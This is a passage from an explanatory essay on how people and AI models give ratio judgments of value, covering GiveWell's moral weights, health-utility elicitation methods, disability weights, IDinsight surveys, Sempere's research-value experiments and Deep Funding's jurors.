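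Until November 2025, GiveWell compared everything with the cash programme of GiveDirectly, a charity that sends poor households about $1,000 each. But GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) concluded that this programme was three to four times as good as previously thought, partly because recipients' spending also raises incomes in nearby villages. If GiveWell had kept the programme as its benchmark, the multiple for nets would have fallen by the same factor, even though the evidence about nets had not changed. GiveWell instead based the benchmark on the direct benefit of extra consumption. As in the two-envelope problem, it helps to choose a unit whose value will not change with new evidence.

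### Five ways to ask

Health economists have several ways to find out how bad people think a condition is. Suppose someone thinks that living with a certain condition is a fifth as bad as being dead. If they answer every question perfectly, they will say:

| Method | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Analog scale | Where does the condition belong on a line from 0 (full health) to 100 (death)? | 20 |
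| Standard gamble | What is the highest risk of immediate death you would accept for a cure? | 20% |
| Time trade-off | If you had 10 years to live with the condition, how many would you give up to be healthy for the rest? | 2 |
| Magnitude estimation | How many times as bad as the condition is death? | 5 |
| Person trade-off | How many people would we have to cure to do as much good as saving 10 lives? | 50 |

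Judges give a ratio directly in magnitude estimation and as a number of people in the person trade-off. On the analog scale they give an absolute score, although they can compare the condition with the scale's fixed ends.

The standard gamble and the time trade-off ask which risk or length of life would make two options equally good. An analyst can convert the answer into a ratio of two differences,

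(full health − condition) / (full health − death)

but the person answering never has to judge a ratio. These methods have their own distortions. Someone who hates taking risks may refuse a 20% chance of death even if the condition is a fifth as bad as death, and someone who cares little about the distant future may readily give up their last two years.

The size of a ratio also depends on which end of the scale is set to zero. If one condition is a tenth as bad as death and another is a fifth as bad, the second is twice as bad as the first. But if death is 0 and full health is 1, life with the first condition is worth 0.9 and life with the second 0.8, so the first is only 1.125 times as good. The person trade-off compares cures, so it measures from full health.

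Rachel Rosser and Paul Kind applied magnitude estimation to illness in 1978. They asked 70 people, including doctors, nurses and patients, how many times as ill a person in one state was as a person in another. The states combined different levels of disability and distress, and respondents judged some of them worse than death. The person trade-off later attracted health economists who wanted to set priorities, because it resembles the decision a health service has to make. But these answers need to be consistent with one another if people are to use them to ration care.

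### Answers that do not multiply

In 1990 the state of Oregon ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness to decide what its public health insurance should cover. The draft list put some minor treatments above life-saving surgery, and the state had to revise it. In *Individual utilities are inconsistent with rationing choices* (1996), Peter Ubel and colleagues tested whether the ratings behind such lists reflect how people want to ration care.

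Economics students answered two surveys. In the first, each student valued three health conditions using an analog scale, a standard gamble or a time trade-off. One condition was a cyst on the hand that hurt about once a month and did not limit use of the hand. *Analog scale, magnitude estimation, and person trade-off as measures of health utility* (Baron, Wu and colleagues, 2001) reports that students using the analog scale rated this cyst 8, where death was 100. By that rating, curing 13 cysts would do more good than saving a life.

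For the second survey, the researchers used each student's earlier answers to write choices between treating different groups of patients. They set the group sizes so that the student should have found both options equally good. Instead, the students strongly favoured treating the more severely ill. Their choices implied that treating these patients was 10 to 100,000 times as valuable as their earlier answers had suggested.

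The rationing choices were not coherent either. A treatment that seemed 10 times as beneficial as another in one scenario could seem 100 times as beneficial in a different one. Ubel and colleagues therefore concluded that policymakers can't simply convert individual ratings into priorities, but shouldn't replace those ratings with person trade-offs until people answer the trade-offs more consistently.

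In *Lack of multiplicative transitivity in person trade‐off responses* (2004), Schwarzinger, Lanoë and colleagues tested directly whether person trade-offs multiply as they should. Earlier studies had found that they did not when the questions named diseases. To keep the students taking part from reacting to a disease's name, the researchers used only standard descriptions of symptoms and limitations.

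Researchers asked 44 master's students to compare four chronic conditions and a fatal one in all 10 possible pairs. They kept the 39 who were willing to make trade-offs and whose answers matched their own rankings of severity. None of the 39 met even a minimum standard of multiplicative consistency. Comparing conditions of similar severity did not help, nor did leaving death out of the comparison. For 22 students, the researchers raised the size of the reference group from 10 people to 100, which made no difference.

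A test that everyone fails doesn't show how large the errors are. Baron and colleagues give an example from 20 people, mostly students, who made magnitude estimates of blindness and deafness. On average, their answers implied that

- blindness in one eye is 0.138 times as bad as blindness in both;
- blindness in both eyes is 0.174 times as bad as being both blind and deaf;
- blindness in one eye is 0.106 times as bad as being both blind and deaf.

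The first two figures multiply to 0.024, but the direct answer was more than four times that. Put the other way round, people judged being blind and deaf to be about 9 times as bad as losing the sight of one eye, while their other answers implied about 42 times. The gap is 0.64 orders of magnitude, close to the 0.7 in Sempere's trial with research, and in the same direction. In the loudness experiments, the error usually went the other way.

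### Fairness, refusal or too little adjustment?

One explanation is that people care about who gets treated as well as how much good the treatment does. Some people want to give every patient an equal chance, and others want to treat the worst-off first. Either principle could lead someone to give much the same answer to every question. If a person always says that curing 20 people of the milder condition equals curing 10 of the worse one, all three ratios in a set are 2, but to be consistent, the ratio between the mildest and worst conditions would have to be 4, the product of the other two.

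Such answers aren't necessarily mistakes. In several surveys, people gave nearly the same priority to saving the life of someone with paraplegia as to saving someone who would return to full health. They may believe paraplegia is a serious loss and still refuse to count it against a patient. If so, their answers measure priority for treatment, which need not be proportional to the health gained, and there is no reason to expect the ratios to multiply consistently.

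Baron and colleagues tested whether fairness fully explains the contradictions. The question "How many times as bad is blindness?" is not about who should get treatment, so people who contradict themselves only because of fairness should give consistent magnitude estimates. But the magnitude estimates were about as inconsistent as the person trade-offs. The researchers also put each person trade-off directly after the equivalent magnitude estimate. Nine of the 20 people now gave identical answers to both, but the contradictions did not decrease.

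The better explanation for these contradictions is that people start from one condition and don't adjust far enough when they judge another. Fairness and analog scores that are too high for mild conditions could still account for much of the gap between ratings and rationing choices. In the same experiment, 19 of the 20 people said that going from blind to blind and deaf was worse than going from healthy to blind. Blindness should then score below 50 on a scale where being blind and deaf is 100. The instructions told people to make the scores match the differences, but 19 of the 20 gave blindness 50 or more.

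The ratio also depends on which condition people are asked to put a number on. They gave that condition a relatively high number, whether it was the milder or the more severe of the two. Asking for the ratio in both directions and taking the geometric mean would cancel this bias if it is equally strong each way.

Refusal to trade is a different problem, because no adjustment can fix it. A person who says no number of cured cysts is worth a life has given an infinite ratio. An analyst can exclude that person, as Schwarzinger and colleagues did with students who wouldn't trade, but the remaining answers then represent only people who accept the question's premise.

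In a second experiment by Baron and colleagues, an interviewer explained to 22 people each inconsistency in their answers and asked whether they could fix it while still giving their true opinions. Nearly all were willing to try, and the average inconsistency of their person trade-offs fell by more than half. In a third experiment, with 60 students, those who practised consistency on one method also became more consistent on the other, but a control group did not.

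Saaty would welcome these results, but they don't fully answer Moss's worry that judges may just be doing arithmetic. After the interviews, people's analog scores and person trade-offs agreed better, which suggests that some revised answers were closer to what people thought. But the improvement came mainly from lower analog scores, probably because the interviewer had also asked people to compare differences. Practice at making ratios multiply consistently seems to have contributed little.

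### From choices to disability weights

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health people lose to each disease, using a disability weight for every condition that runs from 0 for full health to 1 for death. In the 1990s, these weights came from panels of health professionals who made person trade-offs. For the 2010 edition, Joshua Salomon and colleagues switched mainly to binary choices, in which respondents read descriptions of two people in everyday language and said which was healthier. They surveyed about 14,000 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,000 online.

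A model like Thurstone's turned the choices into a position x for each of 220 conditions. These positions form an interval scale, so they don't show where full health and death belong. To find out, the researchers asked some of the online participants a person trade-off in the form of a choice. Which does more good, preventing 1,000 people from getting an illness that kills them quickly, or preventing a larger number from getting a particular lifelong condition? If people are evenly split when the larger number is 5,000, the condition is about a fifth as bad as death, and its weight w is 0.2. A regression then linked the two kinds of answer through a formula like

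ln[w / (1 − w)] = a + b · x

which keeps every weight between 0 and 1. For mild conditions, 1 − w is close to 1, so w is roughly exp(a + b·x). A fixed distance between two positions therefore becomes a fixed ratio between two weights, much as people in Birnbaum's account turn differences into ratios.

The size of that ratio depends on b, which comes from the trade-offs. If two mild conditions have weights of 0.01 and 0.05, raising b by a fifth would change the ratio between them from 5 to about 7 without changing anyone's view of who is healthier. Most participants thus answered an easier question, but the sizes of the weights still depended on person trade-offs. Only the online participants, who were mostly well educated, answered those.

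The health economist Erik Nord, one of Schwarzinger's co-authors, objected in 2013 that it was unclear what "healthier" meant to participants, and that the study had overstated how much countries agreed. The results for most countries correlated closely with the pooled results. But the correlation would be just as high if one country's positions were twice as far apart as another's, and the ratios between its weights would then be very different from the other country's.

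Some weights also changed a lot between editions. The weight for blindness fell from about 0.6 in earlier editions to about 0.2, which eye specialists disputed. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from about 0.03 to 0.2 in the next edition, after the researchers rewrote its description.

GiveWell uses disability weights from this study to value treatments that don't save lives. It gives clubfoot in both feet a weight of 0.237, based on a similar condition, and values a full year of healthy life at 2.3. Curing 100 children for 50 years is then worth

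100 × 0.237 × 50 × 2.3 ≈ 2,725 doublings of consumption

The 2.3 comes from dividing the value of preventing a death at each age from 10 upwards by the years of life remaining and averaging the results. GiveWell uses other ratios to calculate how many times as valuable curing clubfoot is as doubling someone's income, which makes its weights coherent. But the experiments above suggest that people asked for this ratio directly might give a very different answer.

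### Asking the people affected

GiveWell's staff used to supply the moral weights. In August 2019, their median answers were 47 doublings of consumption for preventing the death of a child under five and 85 for preventing the death of anyone older. GiveWell worried that its staff knew too little about the lives of the people they were trying to help, so it paid the research organisation IDinsight to ask people living in poverty. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the results from 1,820 people in Ghana and Kenya.

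The survey asked about money and death in two ways. In one, interviewers described a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over 10 years, and asked how much people would pay, in instalments if they wished, for a medicine or vaccine that would lower this to 15. The average answer was $393, adjusted for local prices. Dividing that by the reduction in risk, 5 in 1,000, gives a value of about $79,000 per life.

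In the other method, people chose between programmes for their community. For example, one programme might save six children and give $1,000 each to five families, while another saved five children and gave $1,000 each to ten families. The interviewers kept raising the number of cash transfers to see when people would switch. Saving one young child was worth 91 transfers by the central estimate, but the margin of error ran from about 5 to 178.

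GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) converts the survey's results into doublings of consumption. The weights give very different results for the nets in Congo, counting only deaths prevented.

| Source of the weight | Value of preventing a young child's death | Nets compared with cash |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | 47 | 4 times as good |
| GiveWell now, ages one to four | 127 | 10 times |
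| Survey, willingness to pay | 143 | 12 times |
| Survey, choices between programmes | 318 | 26 times |

With the old staff weight, nets would fall below the current minimum of 6 times if only deaths were counted. The survey also reversed the age ranking, since both methods put young children above older people.

A medicine that prevents twice as many deaths should be worth about twice as much to someone who can easily afford it. Redfern and colleagues asked each person about reductions in the risk of death of both 5 and 10 in 1,000. People who passed a test of basic probability offered an average of $361 more for the larger reduction, nearly double what they offered for the smaller one. But the difference between people who saw the larger reduction first and people who saw the smaller one first was only $216, too little to be proportional. As with Hsee's dictionaries, people responded more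 to an amount when they had another to compare it with.

GiveWell notes that in an earlier pilot, people would pay only about twice as much for a medicine that was 30 times as effective. Dividing the payment by the reduction in risk would then make a life worth a fifteenth as much, just because the interviewer had described a better medicine. Many people also struggled with small probabilities, and only about a third knew that a risk of 1 in 100 is larger than 2 in 1,000.

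The choices between programmes avoided small probabilities, but many people refused to trade lives for money. About 38%, and more than half in Ghana, always chose to save more children, even when the alternative was $10 million in cash transfers. Some said that life is sacred and can't be compared with money. Others doubted that the cash would reach people or be well spent, which has nothing to do with the value of a life. These refusals made the estimated value of a life much higher and less reliable.

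GiveWell moved its weights only partway towards the survey's results. It first gave children's and adults' deaths the same weight, 100, then adjusted for age using a survey of about 70 of its largest donors. The weights now rise from 84 for a newborn to 134 for a child aged five to nine, then fall to 12 for people over 80. GiveWell calls the result unsatisfactory because it grew out of separate projects and practical adjustments rather than a clear rationale. That seems fair, though the survey gave it no obviously better number.

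In 2025 pilots in Kenya and India, IDinsight tried to improve the questions. The interviewers gave people more time to think, asked them to explain the task in their own words, and warned them that hypothetical answers are often unrealistic. *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that none of this made the answers more consistent. About a quarter of the Kenyan participants still said no number of cash transfers could outweigh one more child's life. Many also refused to trade cash for reducing anaemia in children, and nearly everyone refused to trade it for a young woman's access to contraception.

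These refusals probably reflect the form of the question more than an infinite value for health. People do decide how much of their own money to spend on medicine, and they often buy surprisingly little preventive care even when it is cheap. Taken literally, the refusals would make cash useless as a unit, because if both a child's life and access to contraception are worth more than any amount of money, money can't show which is worth more, or by how much. IDinsight therefore recommends asking what people would pay, and its *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power* adds that GiveWell plans to collect more such answers and to study what people choose in real life.

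## What happened when experts gave ratios for research and funding?

Many of the people IDinsight interviewed refused to say how much cash is worth a life. The six effective altruism researchers who compared 15 documents in March 2022 did give numbers, but these differed enormously, both between researchers and within a single researcher's answers.

### Fifteen documents

For *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Nuño Sempere used an app that showed two documents and asked how many times as valuable the first was as the second. The documents ranged from a comment on an online forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. The app chose the pairs by merge sort, which orders a list by merging shorter sorted lists. This takes a few dozen comparisons instead of the 105 needed to cover every pair, and it rules out cycles of preference.

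Sempere then calculated each document's value relative to a paper about Goodhart's law, which seemed to be near the middle of the range. He found every chain of comparisons between the two documents in which value only rose or only fell, and took the geometric mean of the ratios they implied. For example, if two chains imply that a document is 60 and 20 times as valuable as the Goodhart paper, and a direct comparison gives 25, its value is about 31.

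The six researchers ranked the documents in fairly similar orders, but they disagreed about how much more valuable some were than others. Fin Moorhouse's values covered 5.1 orders of magnitude, so the best document was worth about 130,000 times as much as the worst. Gavin Leech's covered 12.6, a factor of about 4 trillion. The average range was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

Leech defended a gap of this size in a comment. He argued that the book *Superintelligence* has 100,000 times as many readers as a wiki stub, concerns an issue over 1,000 times as important and makes 1,000 times as many new points. Multiplying these gives 11 orders of magnitude. But the calculation counts some of the gap twice if the book has more readers partly because its subject matters more and it has more to say.

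The researchers also contradicted themselves. Three of Misha Yagudin's ratios, multiplied together, made one document 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as valuable as another, but Yagudin gave a ratio of 33 when comparing the two directly. The direct answer was also lower than the product in Sempere's earlier trial and in the judgments of blindness and deafness. Leech took particular care to be consistent, yet some of Leech's answers implied a ratio of 10 between two of the documents, while others implied 50,000.

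Some participants weren't sure what "value" meant. Linch Zhang, one of the six, said he had little intuition for how much difference a piece of research had made, because most of its impact depends on whether it leads to something specific, such as a better decision by a funder. Zhang also rated one of his own essays well above the others' ratings, though he was not generous to another. Sempere had hoped to turn the combined values into a unit of research value that forecasters could use to predict the worth of new projects, but he dropped the plan after seeing the answers.

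### Good agreement, large errors

Jonas Moss analysed the same data and was impressed by how much the researchers agreed. In *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, he fitted a regression to the logarithms of each researcher's answers and compared the six lists of values with a concordance coefficient. The coefficient is 1 when the lists are identical and falls if they differ in order, average level or spread. It was 0.70 for all six lists together, and for pairs of researchers it ranged from 0.40 (Moorhouse and Leech) to 0.91 (Leech and Yagudin).

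The errors within each person's answers were nevertheless large. Their standard deviation ranged from 0.86 to 2.22 in natural logarithms, or a factor of 2.4 to 9. Leech's was the highest, but it dropped to 0.87 without his four outliers.

Judges can have a high agreement coefficient and still make large errors, because the coefficient measures their disagreement relative to the spread of the items. Values that cover 7.6 orders of magnitude have a standard deviation of roughly 2 orders of magnitude, and so a variance of 4. If agreement is 0.70, about 30% of that variance, or 1.2, comes from disagreement between judges. This corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.1 orders of magnitude, so each judge typically differs from the shared value by a factor of 12, and two judges typically differ from each other by a factor of 35.

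If the same judges assessed a shortlist whose true values typically differ from the average by only a factor of 2, the variance they share would fall to 0.09. If their disagreements stayed as large as before, agreement would drop from 0.70 to 0.07. The real drop should be less severe, because people probably make smaller errors when they compare similar items. But a funder's shortlist rarely contains items as different in value as a forum comment and the founding paper of a field, so 0.70 is too optimistic for most funding decisions.

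The spread of values also depends on how the answers are combined. Leech's values for the 15 documents span about 9 orders of magnitude with Moss's regression and 12.6 with Sempere's chains. For all six researchers together, Moss's 95% interval for Shannon's paper runs from 44 to 10,740 times the value of the reference item. Moss suspects that this range is wide partly because only some researchers allow for the chance that someone else would soon have invented information theory.

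### Nine grants, two methods

Leech, Yagudin, Ozzie Gooen and Jaime Sevilla took part again in September 2022, with Daniel Filan and an anonymous participant. For *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere asked them to value the nine large grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2018 to reduce risks from AI. This time he carefully defined value as how much good each grant turned out to do compared with a world in which Open Philanthropy had not made it, so a grant to a project that would have found the money elsewhere might count for little. The participants gave ranges instead of single numbers.

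Each participant was meant to use two methods. In the first, they compared pairs of grants in the app. In the second, a tree, they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, then compared the reference grants with one year of work by Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher.

The two methods often gave 90% intervals that did not overlap, even for the same person and the same grant. For example, one method might give 10 to 100 and the other 500 to 1,000. If both intervals contain the true value, they must overlap, so people whose 90% intervals are right 90% of the time should get non-overlapping intervals for at most a fifth of the grants. Sempere thinks the intervals were too narrow, perhaps because some participants were estimating the average outcome instead of the range of possible outcomes.

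About a month later, the group discussed the grants for an hour. Sempere then asked each participant to divide roughly 100 units of value between them, and most of the final intervals overlapped. For one grant, the narrowest interval was 48 to 90, and another was −16 to 54, with the negative values allowing for some harm. All six intervals for that grant included 48 to 54, but the widest, 0.1 to 1,000, would overlap with almost any other estimate.

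Sempere treats this convergence as a weak sign of accuracy, since people can come to agree by sharing what they know or by trying to fit in. The question had also changed from comparing pairs with no upper limit to dividing 100 units, which leaves less room for disagreement, so it's unclear how much of the convergence came from talking. A commenter on the first experiment had warned that reviewers who share opinions may give more weight to each other's criticisms than to each other's praise. Leech suggested allocating some of the money according to the rankings people gave before the discussion.

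The whole exercise took 2.6 to 4.9 hours of work per grant. Sempere thought practice might reduce this to one hour. Even at the existing rate, the equivalent of half to two full-time staff could evaluate the 300 to 1,000 grants he guessed effective altruist funders make each year.

He still concluded that weighty decisions need an explicit model of how a project leads to impact. His example was the grant to the University of Oxford for research on the global politics of AI. He assumed

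- a 12% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence before 2030;
- a 30% chance that, if so, this happens in Britain;
- a 90% chance that, if so, the company DeepMind builds it;
- a rise from 50% to 55% in the chance that it goes well, thanks to the Oxford group.

The group would then reduce the risk of catastrophe by

0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.16%

Sempere's post gives 0.081%, apparently because he also multiplied by the initial 50%. In a second version, he replaced the probabilities with ranges and reported 0.52%. Those ranges give about 0.052% on average, so he seems to have misplaced a decimal point.

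These mistakes support his conclusion, because readers can find them with a calculator and can change the 30% if they doubt it. One participant assigned the Oxford grant 71% of the value of all nine grants, 3.3 times as much as the next best, and readers can't tell whether that number contains an error of the same size.

### Jurors for open-source software

Deep Funding, a larger experiment with ratio judgments, divides money among the software projects that the Ethereum blockchain depends on. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, proposed that AI models suggest a weight for every project and human jurors compare a small sample of pairs to show which suggestions are best. According to Gitcoin's *Deep Funding*, the pilot had $170,000 for projects and $80,000 in prizes.

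*The Pairwise Paradigm* (2025) argues for comparing pairs because attention is scarce and comparing two things is more engaging than filling in a long ballot. It also argues that random pairs show voters projects they have never heard of, so projects gain less from marketing themselves.

By the end of March 2025, jurors had chosen the more valuable project in 611 pairs and given a multiplier between 1 and 1,024 for each. Some pairs matched projects that Ethereum uses directly, such as its main programs and languages. When exactly two jurors saw the same pair of this kind, they picked the same winner 63% of the time. The other pairs matched software that those projects rely on, and when exactly two jurors saw one of these, they agreed on the winner 89% of the time.

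Two jurors choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. If jurors judge independently and are equally reliable on every pair, 63% agreement means that each picks the consensus winner about 75% of the time, and 89% means about 94%. But these agreement rates come from only 60 and 28 pairs.

Easy questions also contributed a lot to the 89%. The lists of supporting software mixed vital components with trivial ones, and *Lessons from Building Verdict* describes that part of the trial as largely a failure. Its author, Allan Niemerg, who later rebuilt the jurors' app, calls it absurd to compare a critical library with a package that formats text. Jurors will agree about such a pair, but their agreement is little evidence of how well they can judge close cases.

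Jurors spent a median of 2.8 minutes on each pair of direct projects and 1.3 minutes on each pair of supporting projects. Taking longer made no clear difference for direct projects. For supporting projects, the juror who took longer usually gave a smaller multiplier but rarely chose a different winner. This might be a reason to ask for more and faster judgments, or it might mean that large multipliers are often hasty.

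Published counts of the jurors differ because they cover different sets of answers. For example, David Gasquez, who competed to predict the jurors' answers, analysed the data available to competitors (Gasquez, in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*).

| Answers counted | Jurors | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Direct projects, to March 2025 | 30 | 402 |
| Supporting software, to March 2025 | 21 | 209 |
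| Whole trial, about nine months | 45 | about 650 |
| Contest data that Gasquez analysed | 37 | 407 |

The first two rows add up to 51 jurors, but anyone who judged both kinds of pair would be counted twice. That may be why the whole trial has more comparisons but fewer people than those rows combined. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the organisers' account, reports 700 comparisons, of which 628 are public. The 407 comparisons exclude those the organisers withheld to decide the contest. *Distilled Human Judgment*, an appeal for contestants, gives a rougher figure of 50 to 70 jurors.

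### Did the jurors exaggerate?

The median multiplier in the trial was 5, but when the organisers fitted a single list of weights to all the answers, the median ratio between projects was 1.8. Niemerg concludes that jurors overestimated differences by a factor of about 3.

Part of that gap would appear even if nobody exaggerated. Jurors disagreed 40% of the time about which project was better. Suppose ten people compare projects A and B. Six say that A is worth 5 times as much, and four say that B is. On the logarithmic scale, the opposing answers mostly cancel, and their average is

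(6 − 4)/10 × log 5 = 0.2 × log 5

which corresponds to a ratio of 5 to the power 0.2, or 1.4. All ten may have meant exactly what they said. To separate exaggeration from disagreement, an analyst could fit each juror's answers separately and check whether the direct multipliers are larger than the ones implied by that juror's other answers. The median juror in Gasquez's data made only 12 comparisons, so there would be few such checks for any one person.

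Gasquez found that individual jurors were good at ordering projects but bad at judging how much better one was than another. No juror's choices formed a cycle, but some jurors' multipliers were inconsistent with each other (if A is worth 2 times B and B is worth 3 times C, A should be worth 6 times C). Jurors who answered 5 may often have meant little more than "clearly better". When Niemerg had AI models imitate the jurors, the models also gave round multipliers such as 5, whatever ratio the underlying weights implied.

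The most extreme answer was the 999 for Solidity over Remix. Solidity's share was about a quarter of the money, and Niemerg doesn't report what it would have been without that answer. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, the contestant duemelin applied least squares to 374 of the comparisons and gave Solidity 10.5%, which suggests that its share is fragile. The largest share in that fit, 16.8%, went to the repository of formal proposals for changing Ethereum. *Deep Funding*, a list of open problems on Gasquez's website, reports that the same repository got 30% in the pilot, under a different formula, and that jurors found this unreasonable.

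The formulas differ mainly in how they treat outliers. Least squares penalises the square of each residual u, so an answer pulls on the weights in proportion to how badly it fits. The Huber loss, which the pilot's prediction market used, is

- u²/2 if the size of u is at most δ;
- δ · (|u| − δ/2) if it is larger.

With the Huber loss, an answer's influence stops growing once its distance from the fitted value exceeds the threshold δ. If three jurors say that one project is worth 2, 2 and 999 times as much as another, least squares on the logarithms gives a ratio of about 16, while the Huber loss gives about 3.3 if δ is 1 in natural logarithms. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta explain in *Deep Funding* that the market used the Huber loss and the contest used least squares, so the same answers could produce different sets of "correct" weights.

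A few jurors can strongly influence the scores. When Gasquez removed one juror's 17 comparisons, about 4% of the data, the projects' scores changed by 34% on average. Removing any other juror changed them by less than 6%.

### Why both projects moved away from pairs

Sempere ended his second experiment by asking people to divide 100 units, and some participants found this more convenient and less painful than comparing pairs. Niemerg made a similar change for supporting software. Maintainers now see a table of everything their project relies on, with weights that an AI model has filled in, and they correct the ones they disagree with. A typical maintainer changes 4 to 7 entries in a list that might have 70.

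The most obvious reason is effort, since nine grants need only nine numbers, while comparing all the pairs would take 36 judgments. Someone who types 25% next to Solidity in a table can also see where the money would go, which the juror who answered 999 had no way of knowing. And shares of a total can't contradict one another, so nobody has to reconcile them afterwards.

Dividing a total still produces ratios, since 71 units against 21.2 means 3.3 times as much. But a single list of shares hides how noisy a judge is, which contradictions between pairs would show. Very small values are also awkward to express. On Leech's scale for the 15 documents, the top few would get almost all of the 100 units, and a wiki stub would get a number with nine or more zeros after the decimal point. Most people would write 0 or 1 instead, and writing 1 would make the stub worth a hundredth of the total.

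Experts may also be influenced by a table that is already filled in. Maintainers told Niemerg that the AI had correctly identified the top three to five items in nearly every case, but they had seen its answers before giving their own. They did correct it when they had information it lacked. One maintainer, for example, argued for giving much more weight to software that would be important in an upcoming change to Ethereum.

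Niemerg kept pairs for the direct projects, but added AI-written summaries and a suggested winner and multiplier. Jurors liked the summaries best, because few people know all 98 projects in the current round. The suggestions are riskier. Niemerg based them on weights developed by Gasquez and told the AI model to depart from those weights less than 10% of the time. Jurors see the suggestions before they answer, and the organisers use their answers to judge contestants' weights, including Gasquez's. A close match could mean that the weights are good or that the jurors followed the suggestions.

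Gasquez himself defends pairwise comparisons in *Weight Allocation Mechanism Evals* (2025), arguing that it is easier to say that one prefers A to B than that A deserves 30% and B 20%, and that nobody can assign percentages to thousands of projects at once. This seems right for long lists of unfamiliar items, but people can keep the whole list in view when they compare Sempere's nine grants or a maintainer's own software.

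The organisers also considered dropping the multiplier and asking only which project was better. They kept the multiplier to avoid spreading the money too evenly. If every project gets a similar share, a team can double its funding by splitting its code into two repositories.

Recruiting jurors has remained a problem despite changes of format. After its public launch in December 2025, the new app attracted about 50 logins, and roughly 20 people finished. Niemerg therefore recommends requiring every project to provide a juror before it can receive money. These jurors would know the software well, but they would have a stake in the result.

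### Exchange rates for AI safety work

A blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment, and especially in grantmaking, to compare different kinds of work. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* uses 50 of the 61 responses, because most of the others failed a comprehension question. The reference item was one extra alignment researcher graduating from a training programme such as MATS. The median answers imply the following values.

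| Item | Value in researchers |
|---|---|
| Typical policy worker | 0.7 |
| AI journalist | 1.2 |
| Good maker of explanatory videos | 2 |
| Technical AI academic | 5 |
| $1 million for a good grantmaker | 8 |
| Extraordinary policy worker | 15 |
| Big AI company's safety orientation, 5 points better | 20 |
| US government's AI policy, 5 points better | 65 |

One researcher is thus worth $125,000. A 5-point improvement in US policy is worth about $8.1 million, or 32.5 video makers. One reader found this extremely implausible, since the US government can make binding rules for all leading AI companies. The reply was that the best AI think tanks seem influential and ask for grants of $2 million to $5 million, so perhaps $8 million could buy such an improvement.

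That reply is about cost. To a grantmaker, money is worth whatever it can achieve, so anyone who values it must first estimate what good projects cost. If $8 million could improve US policy by 5 points, the money and the improvement are equally valuable by definition, however important US policy is. The disagreement may therefore be about what think tanks can accomplish.

It may also be about what "5 points" means. Another reader first took it as 5% of the government's current competence on AI risk, which he considered close to zero, and preferred the video makers. He still leaned towards them after reading the survey's definition. A third reader noted that adding a person to a MATS cohort costs only a fourth or a fifth of the survey's rounded price of $100,000 for a researcher. Others replied that the last person admitted is probably weaker than the average graduate, and that many students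 have already spent hundreds of hours preparing at someone else's expense.

Comparing everything with one reference item makes each respondent's answers coherent, but the medians can still mislead. Suppose three people value the policy improvement at 10, 65 and 100 researchers and a video maker at 10, 1 and 2. The medians are 65 and 2, and dividing them values the policy improvement at 32.5 video makers. But the three people's own ratios are 1, 65 and 50, with a median of 50. A funder comparing the two should calculate each person's ratio first and then take the median.

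### AI models as reviewers of proposals

*LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (Ding, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee used an AI model, which can compare many pairs without fatigue, to rank applications for time on the lab's neutron source. The facility gets more than 500 proposals in each round. At most three experts score each proposal, and each expert reads no more than nine. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared every pair of proposals for the same instrument in the same round and named a winner or a tie. The researchers converted these results into Bradley-Terry strengths for three instruments over 20 past rounds.

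The rank correlation between the model's ranking and the experts' scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, and was often around 0.6. It rose to at least 0.5 when the researchers removed the tenth of proposals where the two rankings differed most, but removing those proposals is bound to raise it. The researchers also used each ranking to break ties in the other, which raises the correlation slightly. Each comparison by the model cost about half a cent, against an estimated $55 for a human review. Even when the model compared every pair, ranking 30 to 70 proposals was 346 to 823 times cheaper than human review.

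Ding and colleagues call pairwise comparison logically superior to individual scoring, but they didn't have the model score proposals one at a time, so their experiment can't show that comparing proposals worked better. Huang and Zhou tried both methods on conference papers, and the methods ranked the papers about equally well.

To see which ranking was better, the Oak Ridge team looked at the publications from accepted proposals. Their measure averages the proposals' positions in the ranking, from 1 at the top to 0 at the bottom, giving more weight to proposals that led to more papers. For one instrument, the AI scored 0.481 and the experts 0.474. For another, the AI scored 0.542 and the experts 0.514. The team concluded that the AI is no worse than the experts at finding proposals that lead to publications. But a random order would score 0.5 on average, so neither ranking predicted publications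 much better than chance. The test is hard because rejected proposals had no chance to produce papers, so it compares only proposals the experts had already judged good enough to accept.

In 2026, AI models also supplied ratio judgments for Deep Funding. To fill in the maintainers' tables, Niemerg had a model argue the strongest case for each of two pieces of software before it chose a winner and a multiplier. The multiplier could be 2 to 5 for similar items and as high as 10,000 in extreme cases. Gasquez had earlier collected 612 comparisons from nine models and led the contest's public leaderboard for most of the time without using any juror data. Adding the jurors' answers did not improve his score. The models' comparisons evidently already reflected much of what the jurors thought, based on information from the internet or descriptions of the projects, but this does not show that the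 jurors were right.

### What could count as the right answer?

None of these projects had a true list of values to compare its results with. Yeung and colleagues say outright that nobody can measure a project's true share of the credit in practice, and that a small jury's estimate will be noisy and perhaps biased. They hope that a prediction market, in which traders bet on what the jury will say, can do better than the jury itself. If w is the true share and b is the jury's bias, the jury's answer is on average

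w + b

Traders who know something about w but nothing about b should push the price towards w. But hundreds of the jurors' answers are now public. A trader who has studied them can predict the jury's habits, such as often multiplying by 5, and will make more money by betting on w + b.

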